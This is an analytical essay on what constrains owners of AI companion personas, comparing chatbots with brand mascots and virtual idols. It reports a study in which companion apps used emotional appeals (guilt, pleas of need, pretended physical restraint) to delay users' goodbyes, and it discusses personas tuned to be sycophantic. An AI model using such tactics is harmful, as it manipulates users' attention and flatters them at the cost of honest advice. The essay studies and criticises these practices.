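Klein and Leffler argue in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that the hope of repeat business makes a company keep its word only when the future profit it would lose by breaking a promise exceeds the immediate gain. This requires a price sufficiently above cost, since losing a customer reduces a company's profit only if that customer was profitable.

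Take an invented companion app with one million subscribers, each worth a margin of $10 a month. The owner has promised to keep its persona stable, and breaking that promise would make 5% of subscribers leave for good. That costs $500,000 a month, starting next month. With a monthly discount factor of 0.98, a dollar received a month from now is worth 98 cents today, so the total loss in today's money is:

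$500,000 × (0.98 + 0.98² + 0.98³ + …) = $500,000 × 0.98 / (1 − 0.98) = $24.5 million

The owner would therefore turn down a one-off gain of $10 million from re-tuning the persona but accept one of $30 million.

However, many commercial gains recur. Re-tuning might reduce running costs or increase advertising income every month. An owner that lost one subscriber in twenty would more than make up for the lost $500,000 if re-tuning raised the monthly margin on each of the 950,000 remaining subscribers by 53 cents.

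The restraint also depends on how users behave. Each row below changes one assumption in the example:

| Assumption | Value of the lost profit |
|---|---|
| Original example | $24.5 million |
| Only one in five of those who would leave notices the change | $4.9 million |
| Attachment keeps half of them from leaving | $12.3 million |
| They leave but return after six months | $2.8 million |
| 5% of subscribers would have left each month anyway | $6.7 million |
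| A good rival raises the share who leave to 15% | $73.5 million |

Changes in a persona can be particularly hard for users to detect. Replika's users could tell immediately that their companions now refused erotic roleplay, but a persona that started correcting fewer of its users' errors might seem the same in any single conversation. Businesses that test a model regularly are more likely than individuals to catch such a change.

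Attachment makes leaving harder, because the user loses the companion as well as the service. The users most hurt by a change may therefore be among the last to cancel. The user who sought extra shifts to regain GPT-4o was willing to pay OpenAI after it had taken the model away.

A small protest is little threat to an owner unless it spreads. If all 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection belonged to subscribers who left for good, the loss at the invented margin of $10 would be about $3.1 million, which is minor for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Protest can still matter more than this loss, because news coverage may warn other customers or attract regulators.

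Competition strengthens the restraint by giving dissatisfied users a rival to switch to, but it also tends to lower prices, which can weaken the restraint. If a rival raised the share of users who leave to 15% but forced the owner to cut its margin from $10 to $3, the owner would lose about $22 million, less than in the original example. Rivals restrain an owner most when users can switch easily and each subscriber is still profitable. They protect honesty only if at least one of them offers a more honest persona and users can tell that it is more honest.

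### Appeals that keep users talking

An owner can also use the persona to make leaving harder. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and looked for replies that used emotion to delay the departure.

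They found such replies in 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid these replies, but one app isn't enough to establish that its purpose made the difference. The audit also doesn't show that the other owners trained for this behaviour. A model could have learned it from fiction, where clingy characters are common.

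The researchers measured the effect by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar farewell and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
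|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

The paper reports that these replies increased engagement "by up to 14×". That figure counts messages sent and is relative to a baseline near zero. The most effective reply produced about three extra messages and 82 extra seconds. Curiosity explained the success of the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain why people wrote more after the others. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. Many kept answering out of politeness, and in a sample of continued conversations, three-quarters of participants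 said again that they wanted to leave.

The "one more thing" reply was the most effective appeal and one of the safest for the owner. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more likely to say they would stop using the app or criticise it to others. Pleading and pretending to use force provoked a backlash. Commercial pressure might therefore eliminate the crudest tactics and leave the subtle ones in place. An owner could reach the same result by learning from its A/B tests, without anyone deciding to manipulate users.

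The experiment measured how much people delayed ending one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Cancelling a subscription is a different decision, and users could tire of repeated appeals to stay. Owners sometimes remove messages meant to keep users talking, as OpenAI did with some of ChatGPT's teasers.

### Why a familiar tone gets more protection than honesty

Users can recognise a colder reply at once, but they often need to know the right answer already to recognise a dishonest one. Their complaints therefore give the owner better information about the persona's tone than about its values.

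The GPT-4o protest fits this pattern. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, Wu classified 37% under trust and continuity of the relationship and 31% under style and quality of response. Wu had no separate category for factual accuracy or willingness to disagree. OpenAI responded by making its newer models warmer, though some people with AI companions were still mourning GPT-4o, according to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*. Users partly succeeded in protecting a tone they liked, but the model they campaigned for was more sycophantic than its replacement.

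Training for approval can reinforce the problem, because models may learn to exploit people's desire for social connection, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out. Users who become attached to a model then have a reason to defend it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement. An owner could therefore have the most difficulty correcting the persona that most needs it.

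Not all users want flattery, however. One of Lee's survey respondents welcomed GPT-5 because the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". Others regarded being "called out" by a companion as a milestone in the relationship. De Freitas and colleagues, in their work on Replika, cite evidence that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by moral traits than by memories. Many users might object strongly if they noticed a persona becoming less honest, but they may not notice, because flattery is easy to mistake for kindness.

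When users don't recognise a harmful change, the owner can profit from the wrong behaviour under the reputation model. Suppose the invented app makes its persona more flattering. One percent of subscribers notice and leave for good, while 4% who were about to leave decide to stay. The change saves the owner a net 3% of its subscribers, worth $14.7 million by the same calculation. The owner would lose money if it later restored the persona's honesty and those subscribers left as a result.

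## How companies keep brand characters consistent

Companies owned popular characters long before they owned chatbots. Walt Disney's studio showed Mickey Mouse to cinema audiences in 1928, and Mars has long advertised M&M's with talking cartoon sweets. Like the owner of an AI persona, each company needs its characters to stay recognisable but also wants to adjust them as the market changes.

### Guides, approvals and licences

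The owner of a character usually writes a guide to it. The guide includes drawings from several angles, with exact colours and proportions, so that hundreds of artists can produce the same figure. It also covers speech and conduct. If the character were an otter that advertises breakfast cereal, the owner might specify that it speaks in short sentences, is never sarcastic, escapes trouble by being clever, and never appears with alcohol or weapons.

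The owner then checks work against the guide before the public sees it. A toymaker that wants to sell a plush otter might submit a sketch, a prototype and then a factory sample, and the owner can reject any of them. Scripts and advertisements go through similar rounds, so in principle someone who knows the character has approved every picture and line.

Many of the companies that submit this work are licensees, which pay to use a character they don't own. The owner has a legal reason to supervise them. A character's name and image can be trademarks, which identify the company responsible for a product. In United States law, a licensee's use of a trademark counts as the owner's only if the owner controls the nature and quality of the goods. An owner that licenses a trademark without exercising this control grants what lawyers call a naked licence, and can lose the trademark. In 2002 a federal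 appeals court ruled that a company had lost its rights to the name "Leonardo Da Vinci" for wine because it had let a winery use the name without properly checking quality, and the court considered the actual quality of the wine irrelevant.

Trademark law gives a trademark owner a reason to control its licensees, but it doesn't require the owner to keep a character's personality the same, and the owner can rewrite the character guide it enforces.

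### Mickey Mouse's better behaviour

Mickey's personality changed a great deal. The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould (1979), in *Mickey Mouse Meets Konrad Lorenz*, described the original Mickey as "rambunctious, even slightly sadistic". In *Steamboat Willie* (1928), Mickey and Minnie make music by squeezing a duck, cranking a goat's tail and playing a cow's teeth like a xylophone.

According to Christopher Finch's semi-official history of Disney's art, which Gould quotes, Mickey then became almost a national symbol, and members of the public and organisations wrote to the studio to complain whenever he misbehaved. Eventually, in Finch's words, "he would be pressured into the role of straight man". In *Fantasia* (1940) he gets a kick for insubordination, and in a 1953 cartoon he goes fishing and can't subdue a clam. Finch's account makes public pressure a likely cause of the change,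 but it doesn't show how much the letters mattered compared with the studio's own plans for Mickey.

As Mickey Mouse became better behaved, Donald Duck took over much of the bad behaviour in Disney's cartoons. A company with several characters can move an awkward trait from one to another. Luka did something similar when it launched a separate app for sexual relationships after restricting sexual content in Replika.

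Mickey's appearance changed along with his conduct. Gould used calipers to measure drawings from the early 1930s, 1947 and the late 1970s. All three of his measurements increased steadily:

| Measurement | Early 1930s | Late 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the eye, as a share of head length | 27% | 42% |
| Length of the head, as a share of body length | 42.7% | 48.1% |
| Distance from nose to front ear, as a share of distance from nose to rear ear | 71.7% | 95.6% |

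The last measurement rose because the artists moved the front ear back, which made the forehead look rounder. Young children have large eyes, large heads and bulging foreheads. Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour, had argued that such features make adults feel affection, even when other species have them. Disney's villains had the opposite proportions. Mortimer, Mickey's rival in a 1936 cartoon, had a snout 80% as long as his head, compared with 49% for Mickey.

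Gould admitted that he was partly having fun, and he measured only one figure from each period, so his numbers are better evidence of the direction of change than of its exact size. He also suspected that the artists hadn't fully realised what they were doing, because the changes were halting and piecemeal. If he was right, the studio accepted a series of small decisions, one by one, that added up to a transformation nobody had planned.

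Disney's artists had to make Mickey look younger without altering the outline that people knew. They kept drawing his head as a circle with ears attached and an oblong snout, and the snout stayed the same length. Mickey remained recognisable for fifty years while Disney replaced his cruelty with good manners. Many people would call that an improvement, although Gould thought Mickey's name had become a byword for blandness.

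### The M&M's characters' new shoes and brief retirement

Mars redesigned its M&M's characters in January 2022 to give them more nuanced personalities. The green one swapped high-heeled boots for sneakers and the brown one moved to lower heels, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson attacked the new designs on air, and a petition to "keep the green M&M sexy" gained almost 21,000 signatures, Fortune (2023) reported. Mars still went ahead with a new character, Purple, that September, which *M&M'S Welcomes First New Character in a Decade* (Mars, 2022) described as "a permanent addition".

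On 23 January 2023 Mars announced an "indefinite pause" for all the M&M's characters and named the comedian Maya Rudolph to replace them. Marketing Dive (2023) first reported this as a major change of strategy and thought a stunt unlikely, although publicity material from December had shown the characters' silhouettes on a football field. Two days later it updated the article to report that Mars had confirmed the characters would stay and that the pause was part of a story leading up to its Super Bowl advertisement. The characters returned on 12 February. Global News reported that Purple, one of the characters, said at a mock press conference that this was "what I was made for".

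Mars made real changes to the M&M's characters when it redesigned them and added a new one, but their withdrawal was publicity. Carlson's criticism gave Mars material for the campaign, but it probably did not force the company to hire Rudolph. Mars told NPR that Rudolph's Super Bowl appearance was already in progress (*M&M's replaces its spokescandies with Maya Rudolph after Tucker Carlson's rants*, 2023).

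Mars could also benefit from the argument. Jessica Adelman, a vice president at the company, told Marketing Dive that when people react, "it means you're relevant". A candy company can joke about retiring its characters because its customers lose nothing they rely on. If Luka jokingly announced an indefinite pause for every Replika, some users would probably grieve before they learned the truth.

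### Measuring a brand's personality

Brands without a mascot can have a personality too. Aaker (1997), in *Dimensions of Brand Personality*, defines this as "the set of human characteristics associated with a brand". To find out which characteristics matter, Jennifer Aaker, a marketing researcher, asked 631 people in the United States to imagine brands as people. Each participant rated ten brands on 114 traits, and the study covered 37 brands in all. Aaker then used factor analysis, a method that finds groups of traits whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. Five groups emerged:

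- sincerity, as in Hallmark cards
- excitement, as in the television channel MTV
- competence, as in The Wall Street Journal
- sophistication, as in Guess jeans
- ruggedness, as in Nike shoes.

The same five dimensions fitted the ratings that another 180 people gave to 20 different brands. In later studies, however, Aaker found no ruggedness dimension in Japan or Spain, but did find a peacefulness dimension in Japan and a passion dimension in Spain.

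These dimensions describe impressions, and they mix tone with values. Sincerity includes "honest" but also "cheerful", "sentimental" and "small-town", so a brand could raise its sincerity score by sounding warmer without becoming more truthful. Aaker also chose mostly positive traits, so the scale doesn't directly measure how manipulative a brand seems. An owner that used it to track an AI persona could miss the most important kind of change, such as the persona becoming more manipulative.

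### What happened when a brand made a mistake

*When Good Brands Do Bad* (Aaker, Fournier and Brasel, 2004) tested whether a brand's personality affects how people respond when the brand lets them down. The researchers created an online photography company called Captura and told participants they were trying it out before its launch. Half saw a sincere version, which greeted them with "Hello" and had a sitting St Bernard as its logo. The others saw an exciting version with "Hey!" and a jumping Dalmatian puppy.

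Captura contacted each participant twelve times over two months. It sent them a free camera, developed their pictures and put them in an online album. On day 45, half of the participants in each group learned that an employee had accidentally erased their album. Three days later, Captura apologised and restored it. Participants rated their relationship with the company three times, on scales from 1 to 7. These are the averages for commitment, which covered loyalty and willingness to keep using the service:

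| Version of Captura | Day 22 | Day 47, after the mistake | Day 54, after the apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, no mistake | 3.21 | 4.62 | 4.35 |
| Sincere, album erased | 3.01 | 1.50 | 2.22 |
| Exciting, no mistake | 3.26 | 2.16 | 1.58 |
| Exciting, album erased | 3.18 | 3.17 | 3.00 |

When nothing went wrong, people grew more committed to the sincere company and lost interest in the exciting one. Erasing the album halved commitment to the sincere company, and recovering the photographs restored only part of it. Commitment to the exciting company barely changed. According to Aaker and colleagues, the responses differed because the mistake contradicted people's belief that the sincere Captura was reliable, while the apology and recovery gave them their first good evidence that the exciting one could be trusted.

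The paper describes the mistake as reinvigorating relationships with the exciting brand. But the mistake seems to have stopped a decline in commitment rather than produced a gain. The two groups whose albums vanished also differed less clearly than the table suggests. By the end, the exciting company was significantly ahead on two of the four relationship measures, but not on commitment or satisfaction.

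The published analysis covers only 40 people, ten in each row of the table. The individual ratings behind the final 3.00 had a standard deviation of 2.12, so the average has a standard error of about 0.67 (2.12 / √10) and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 4.5. The sincere company said it was "very sorry" and the exciting one apologised more casually, so the wording may also account for some of the difference. Aaker and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that some readers may doubt whether participants formed relationships with Captura at all.

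### How the result has held up

The experiment was nevertheless influential. *A systematic review of brand transgression, service failure recovery and product-harm crisis* (Khamitov, Grégoire and Suri, 2019) uses it as the starting point for a survey of 66 articles on brands that break customers' expectations. Later studies give it mixed support.

There is some evidence that people forgive exciting brands more easily. *Too Exciting to Fail, Too Sincere to Succeed* (Sundar and Noseworthy, 2016) reports four studies of products that felt worse than they looked. People sometimes liked the mismatch when the brand was exciting. But *How brand personality and failure-type shape consumer forgiveness* (Hassey, 2019) reports three online surveys with 475 people, in which participants more readily forgave failures that contradicted what they expected of a warm or competent brand. This is close to the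 opposite of the Captura result.

The type of failure may matter as much as the brand's personality. Lee, Hong and Son (2024), in *What Did You Expect*, showed 167 people a fictional carmaker that seemed either sincere or competent, followed by news of either faulty ignition switches or cheating on emissions. The sincere company's average rating was 3.84 out of 7 after the faulty switches and 2.55 after the cheating. For the competent company, the ratings were 3.33 and 2.95, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sincere company was therefore rated at least as well as the competent one after a technical failure, which is hard to reconcile with the Captura experiment, where the sincere company lost so much over an employee's blunder.

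None of these studies repeated the two-month design, and there is some reason to distrust small experiments in this field. In 2026 Baskin and colleagues tried to replicate a different study of brand personality, Wentzel's *The effect of employee behavior on brand personality impressions and brand attitudes* (2009), and didn't find the predicted effects. The evidence supports the claim that a brand's personality affects how people react to its failures, but it doesn't establish that sincere brands always suffer more.

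### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Like a brand's character guide, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how a character should speak and what it must never do, and their owners can revise them later. The documents are less alike in how they are applied. A company can send a bad drawing of its character back to the artist with corrections, but a chatbot's reply goes straight to the user, and training doesn't make the chatbot follow its instructions every time. Even after Meta had greatly improved its AI characters, they broke their written instructions in 5.8% of replies.

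The owner of a popular AI persona can't have people approve every reply in advance. Character.AI was answering about 20,000 queries a second in 2024. If each reply took a reviewer ten seconds, the company would need 200,000 reviewers working at once. Owners rely instead on training, automatic filters and tests of sample conversations, which can make bad replies rarer but don't give them the line-by-line control that Disney has over a script. Human performers, including those behind virtual idols, also improvise in character, but their whole audience sees the same performance.

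Changes to a character are easier to detect when everyone sees the same performance. Anyone could see the green M&M's new shoes, and people who disliked them could organise a petition. Chatbot users see only their own conversations, so they are less able to discover that they share a complaint.

The pressure to please people also affects AI personas differently. Every cinema audience saw the same Mickey, so the studio had to avoid offending any large group, and he became bland. A chatbot can give each user a different answer, so an owner that wants to please everyone can have the persona agree with each user instead of making it bland. There is therefore little warning of sycophancy in the history of brand characters, though it may be the greater danger for AI personas.

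People also act on what a chatbot tells them, so when an owner makes a persona more agreeable, the change can alter the advice users receive about their health, money or relationships. Mickey's change from troublemaker to straight man affected what audiences watched but had little direct effect on their decisions. Audiences could also still see the original Mickey, as when cinemas showed *Steamboat Willie* again for his fiftieth birthday, but users can rarely return to a retired chatbot.

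Mickey Mouse has kept his identity while his conduct has changed, and this is the part of his example that best applies to AI personas. An owner could keep a persona's name, voice and favourite jokes for decades while changing how often it tells users something they don't want to hear.

The Captura experiment is a little more encouraging. If it applies to chatbots, owners that present their personas as caring and honest have more to lose from a lapse than owners that sell a playful one. In the reputation model, a larger share of their customers would leave, making a broken promise more expensive. But Captura emailed its customers to tell them what had gone wrong, while users get no such message when a chatbot becomes more flattering.

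## What virtual idols show about ownership and continuity

Virtual idols resemble chatbots more than Mickey Mouse does, because many can answer their audience live. A virtual idol is an entertainer with a drawn or computer-generated body. Many are VTubers (virtual YouTubers), whose performers talk while motion-capture equipment makes an animated figure copy their movements. Fans call the performer the *nakanohito*, Japanese for "the person inside". A company that owns the figure can keep the character's name and appearance while changing the performer, much as a chatbot's owner can put a new model behind an old name.

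### The parts of a virtual idol

The work behind two of the best-known Japanese virtual idols is divided differently. Kizuna AI is a VTuber who plays a cheerful artificial intelligence. Hatsune Miku is a singer whose voice comes from music software.

| Part | Kizuna AI | Hatsune Miku | A companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and appearance | The company Activ8 and its designers | The company Crypton and the illustrator KEI | The owner or the user |
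| Performance | Nozomi Kasuga's voice and movements | Software that uses recordings of Saki Fujita's voice | The underlying model |
| Words | Scriptwriters, and Kasuga's improvisation | Songwriters | The model, following a system prompt |
| Audience's contribution | Art, videos and live comments | Songs, art and videos | Messages, memories and character descriptions |
| Owner | Activ8, then Kizuna AI Inc. | Crypton | The company that runs the app |

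The boundaries between these parts are blurred. Suan (2021) explains in *Performing Virtual YouTubers* that software reads Kasuga's face and converts each expression into a stock one from Japanese animation, such as arched eyes for a smile. Fans' pictures and videos also shape the character by building a shared idea of what Kizuna AI is like, and Kizuna AI has reacted to some of them in later videos.

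### Several voices for Kizuna AI

Kizuna AI's first video appeared on 1 December 2016. In May 2019 Activ8 began a series of ten short videos in which the character split into four identical-looking copies. Kasuga seems to have voiced all four at first, but by the end other performers had taken over two of them. The remaining copy later became a Chinese-speaking version with its own costume. In the story, Kizuna AI wanted more variety to connect with more people.

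The original voice then appeared less often, and one of the new ones spoke in a commercial. Fans suspected that Activ8 was phasing out the original performer, whom it had never named. Morrissy (2019), in *Chinese Kizuna Ai Fans Revolt Amid Rumors*, reported that the character's channel on the Chinese video site Bilibili lost about 100,000 of its nearly one million subscribers in just over a week. The new voices can't account for the whole loss, because it began on 6 August, when two new videos showed the character with a sexualised expression that many fans found disrespectful.

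In *致Kizuna AI粉丝们的一封信* ("A letter to Kizuna AI's fans"), Activ8's founder, Takeshi Osaka, confirmed part of what fans suspected. He wrote that company policy was to feature the new voices so that people would get to know them, while the original voice concentrated on music. He denied any plan to stop the original's activities. He also argued that nobody has a single true self, only the different selves that other people bring out, and hoped that a digital being could live forever if people accepted it as alive. That would require the character to outlast its performers, but Osaka did not give this as the reason for adding voices.

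The complete replacement that had been feared did not happen. *The First Three Months*, krazete's fan history of the dispute, notes that the original performer was appearing regularly again from October 2019. Some fans had also guessed that Activ8 added the voices because Kasuga was exhausted, but the company never confirmed this.

Fans objected less to variety than to a different performer presented as the same character. According to Suan, people who had paid for events felt cheated when someone else appeared as Kizuna AI. Kasuga, the original performer, also played Black-AI, a version of the character with a much blunter, haughtier personality. Suan mentions no similar protest about this version, but Black-AI had her own name and a black costume, so nobody could mistake her for the usual Kizuna AI. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the voice.

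Some viewers may react to such a change before they can identify it. In a forum thread, Birriaman described gradually losing interest in the videos and only later realising that the voice was different (Engineering Nerd, Birriaman and Yuvelir, 2019). This is one person's recollection, but a chatbot user could have the same experience if the company changed the model without announcing it.

### Kizuna AI's reorganisation, hiatus and return

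Activ8 gradually turned the copies into separate characters. It put a small # on one copy's head and a * on the other's, then gave them their own costumes, and eventually new designs and a separate channel. In May 2020 a new company, Kizuna AI Inc., took over the original. Its *Announcement of the Establishment of Kizuna AI Inc* (2020) named Kasuga as the character's voice since autumn 2016 and as an adviser to the company.

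The company said it reorganised to support the character's mission independently, with a new team. Suan attributes the reorganisation partly to the fans' reaction. Anime News Network (2021) reported that the reorganisation followed reports of debt at Activ8, which had recorded a deficit of 675 million yen (about $6.1 million). All three explanations could be true. Recognition gave Kasuga a public position, but the company still owned the character.

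The dispute doesn't seem to have ruined the character commercially. Loo (2022) reported in *VTuber Kizuna Ai Gets Anime Project & AI Spinoff* that the main YouTube channel had more than 2.7 million subscribers in April 2020 and over 3 million by February 2022. These totals are a weak measure of loyalty, because people who stop watching a channel often stay subscribed.

Keeping the same performer didn't keep Kizuna AI's character exactly the same, because Kasuga's performance drifted over four years, as most long-running performances do. In January 2021 Kizuna AI denied, in character, that her voice had changed. She admitted that she had once been less excitable, but asked viewers, "Don't you change as well?" She then re-enacted her first video to prove that she was the original.

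On 26 February 2022 Kizuna AI gave a final concert before an indefinite hiatus. Staff said the hiatus was meant to update her future activities and develop her further. The owner kept using the brand during her absence but did not hire another performer to play her. It introduced #KZN, a singing synthesiser with a related design, and presented it as a companion that would support her "while she is asleep". An animated series about Kizuna AI's world followed in 2023.

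Kizuna AI returned exactly three years after the concert. The explanation in Anitrendz's *Kizuna AI Makes Her Return After Three-Year Long Hiatus* (2025) is again in character: she had reached her limit in connecting with people and needed an update. The company gave no commercial reason for the break. Kizuna AI Inc.'s *Notice Regarding KizunaAI’s Resumption of Activities* (2025) credits Kasuga as the voice and describes a new focus on music, whereas the early videos were mostly jokes and games. On 1 December 2026 the character reached her tenth anniversary, and a birthday concert was planned for the following June, according to わたげーニュース's *キズナアイ活動10周年！豊洲PITで11th Birthday Liveを開催* (2026).

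### New actors for Game Club Project

Game Club Project went further than Activ8 and replaced its performers outright. The group consisted of four fictional high-school students who played video games and performed comedy sketches. It started in January 2018 and attracted nearly 100,000 subscribers within a month, according to Tokyo Otaku Mode's *Game Club Project*. In April 2019 fans found posts by people who said they were the group's voice actors and that its owner, Unlimited, had mistreated them.

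According to Bacharu, a site that collects information about VTubers, Unlimited replaced Miria's voice actor in late June and Haruto's in early July, and the channel lost more than 30,000 subscribers within a week of the new videos. On 17 July, Unlimited's representative apologised for announcing the replacements late, but said it would also replace the other two actors in September.

According to krazete, Unlimited argued that its characters had never been VTubers but "Character YouTubers". On this view, they could continue with new actors, as characters in a cartoon series can. Fans, who had watched them as individuals, were unconvinced. krazete adds that the group's later videos typically drew more dislikes than likes, and that the group disbanded in 2021. Only Miria continued, as a solo act.

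It's hard to tell how much of the anger was about continuity. People who believed Unlimited had mistreated the actors would have had reason to boycott it even if the new voices had been perfect imitations. The group disbanded almost two years after the recasting, so the recasting may not have been the cause. But Unlimited's apology for the late announcement suggests the secrecy had made matters worse. Kizuna AI's copies appeared the same summer, so her fans already had an example of what they feared.

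### Carol without her performer

A-SOUL, a Chinese group of five virtual singers, shows what can happen when an owner accepts that it can't replace a performer. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, launched the group with the talent agency Yuehua Entertainment in November 2020. Deng writes in *Dismissal of a ByteDance-owned virtual singer prompts backlash, claims of abuse* that virtual idols are cheaper to create than human stars. But each of these five depended on a real performer.

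On 10 May 2022 A-SOUL's management announced that one member, Carol, would enter "live stream dormancy". Dao Insights' *ByteDance faces backlash for exploiting employees behind its hit virtual girl group* reports that the announcement gave health and academic plans as the reasons. Fans suspected overwork, low pay and bullying. The management denied the rumours the next day and apologised to fans. On 14 May it confirmed that it had ended the performer's contract, and again denied any bullying.

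Money was central to the dispute. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, cites a report by the state broadcaster's finance channel that Carol brought in 2.14 million yuan in November 2021 alone. The management said performers received a base salary, benefits and 10% of livestream income. Ten percent of the whole sum would have been 214,000 yuan, but the platform and the agency also took shares, and the management published no exact figures. The management also said the project was losing a lot of money. Huanqiu contrasted this with Yuehua's plans to invest more in virtual idols, although a company can reasonably invest in a business that isn't yet profitable.

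The fans' accusations remain allegations, but they changed what the owner could do with the character. TechNode's *Virtual idol group A-Soul prompts overwork debate after canceling a virtual member* (2022) reports a promise not to hire another performer to play Carol and not to add a new member to the group. The owners still had her design, her name and the recordings of her songs, but they could not put Carol in front of an audience without the original performer.

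### Where audiences find the character

Carol's fate is typical of VTubers. *Understanding the Consequences of VTuber Reincarnation* (2026) explains that fans generally consider the performer irreplaceable, so a character ends permanently when its performer leaves. Many performers then return with a new name and appearance, which fans call reincarnation. They rarely announce the connection, probably because their contracts forbid it.

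Owners have reasons to want a character that doesn't depend on one performer. *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?* (Wei, He and Tyson, 2025) lists personal controversies and schedule disruptions among the risks of relying on a performer. A company that can replace a performer also has more power in pay negotiations. The audience and the owner can therefore disagree about what the character is, because fans may identify it with the performer, the part of the production that the owner would most like to be able to replace.

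Still, the performer isn't the whole character. *Can't believe I'm crying over an anime girl* (2025) examined how viewers mourned retired VTubers. Some grieved even though they knew the performer's new identity and could keep watching. They said the new character felt different, even when the performer tried to act similarly. According to the paper, this is because a VTuber's identity also comes from viewers and from fellow VTubers, who often can't follow the performer to a new job. When Kasuga started a YouTube channel under her own name in 2019, fans supported her, but Suan observes that she was clearly not Kizuna AI without the animated body and the team behind it.

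### Hatsune Miku's many writers

Hatsune Miku avoids much of this conflict because she has no performer who improvises and very little official personality. Crypton Future Media, a music software company in Sapporo, released her in August 2007 as a software voice that could sing customers' own songs. Crypton put a girl with long turquoise pigtails on the box and published her age (16), height, weight, and the styles and tempos that suited her voice, but left almost everything else about her open.

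Songwriters gave Hatsune Miku her personalities. In "World is Mine" she is a spoiled girl who expects to be treated like a princess, and in "The Disappearance of Hatsune Miku" she is a program facing deletion. Both portrayals are valid. Fans also gave her a leek to wave in an early video set to a Finnish folk song, and Crypton later used the leek in official merchandise.

Crypton's Piapro Character License lets people draw, animate and write about Miku and share the results, provided they don't charge money, offend public decency or damage the character's image. In 2012 Crypton also put its original illustrations under a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use. A musician can sell a song made with the software, but a company needs Crypton's permission to sell a Miku T-shirt. Crypton therefore controls her name and appearance, much as the owner of a brand character does through its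 guide, while thousands of people decide what she is like.

Hatsune Miku is easy to keep constant because there is little to contradict. Crypton can also change the technology without changing her past. When it moved her voice from Yamaha's Vocaloid system to its own in 2020, every existing song sounded exactly as before. Characters on Character.AI have no such protection when the model changes.

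A chatbot's owner can't make it as stable as Miku by leaving its personality blank. Miku sings words that a songwriter wrote and is responsible for, whereas a chatbot composes its own replies. If a user asks whether to stop taking a medicine, the model's habits of judgement will affect the answer whether or not the owner has written a character for it. A thin official personality would leave those habits undescribed, so users would find it harder to show that the habits had changed.

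### How far a performer resembles a model

A performer and a chatbot's underlying model both supply behaviour that nobody scripted. In a 2020 livestream, a viewer asked Kizuna AI to wash his hands for him. Kasuga, her original performer, instantly told him to wash them himself, then returned to a sweeter voice to explain why handwashing mattered. Suan thinks that the performers added later reproduced Kizuna AI's gestures and manner but lacked this sharpness, and sometimes seemed to be imitating a role. Users who move a companion to a new model run into a similar problem.

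But a performer can resist the owner. The complaints about Unlimited were public before it recast anyone. The VTuber Ironmouse left the American agency VShojo on 21 July 2025 and accused it of withholding money, including more than $500,000 meant for charity. The agency's other performers resigned within three days. Siliconera's *CEO Justin Gunrun Ignacio Announced VShojo Closure* (2025) reports that the chief executive admitted the company had spent money its performers earned and announced that it was shutting down. VShojo's performers kept the rights to their characters, so Ironmouse could leave without giving up her name and appearance.

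Most performers have less power than this. Kasuga voiced one of the most famous VTubers for more than three years before the character's owner confirmed it, and during the 2019 dispute she posted only cryptic remarks about her frustration. When her contract as an adviser ended, Anime Corner's *Kizuna Ai's Voice Actress Kasuga Nozomi Steps Down From Advisor Role* reported that Osaka hoped to keep working with her "as a voice provider", without specifying whether that meant voicing Kizuna AI. Performers who want another job in the industry or have signed confidentiality agreements may say nothing.

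A model has no such power. It can produce text objecting to a change, but its owner can train it not to, and it can't leave for another company or give an interview. Employees who work on a persona can resist changes to it, as OpenAI's tone team did before the April 2025 update, but the company overruled them. When an owner replaces a model, users also lack a witness like the one Game Club Project's fans had, who was inside the production and could tell them what had happened.

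In another respect, an AI persona should be easier to preserve than a virtual idol, which depends on a performer. Performers age, fall ill and lose interest, and companies can't store copies of them. Kizuna AI's return depended on Kasuga's willingness to play her again, and A-SOUL's owners could not have brought back the same Carol without the performer's consent. The owner of an AI model can keep its weights unchanged indefinitely, so retiring a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is a choice.

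## What could bind an owner

An owner that can keep a persona unchanged may still choose to change it. In Lange's view, the owner can wrong its users even before it changes the persona, by inviting them into a relationship that it can change from outside.

### The case against one-sided control

Lange argues that the norms of personal relationships, such as keeping commitments and making amends, presuppose three conditions:

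- **Independence:** what each party contributes comes from within the relationship, not from an outsider's specifications.
- **Non-control:** no outsider can decide at will how either party responds.
- **Non-substitutability:** no outsider can replace either party while the relationship formally continues.

Friendships normally meet all three conditions, and so do many less close relationships. A café manager sets a barista's hours and menu but can't specify the barista's personality. Parents can ask a nanny to be stricter at bedtime, but if they dislike the nanny's temperament, they have to hire someone else. The owner of a companion app, however, can specify a temperament, rewrite it overnight, and replace the underlying model while keeping the same conversation history.

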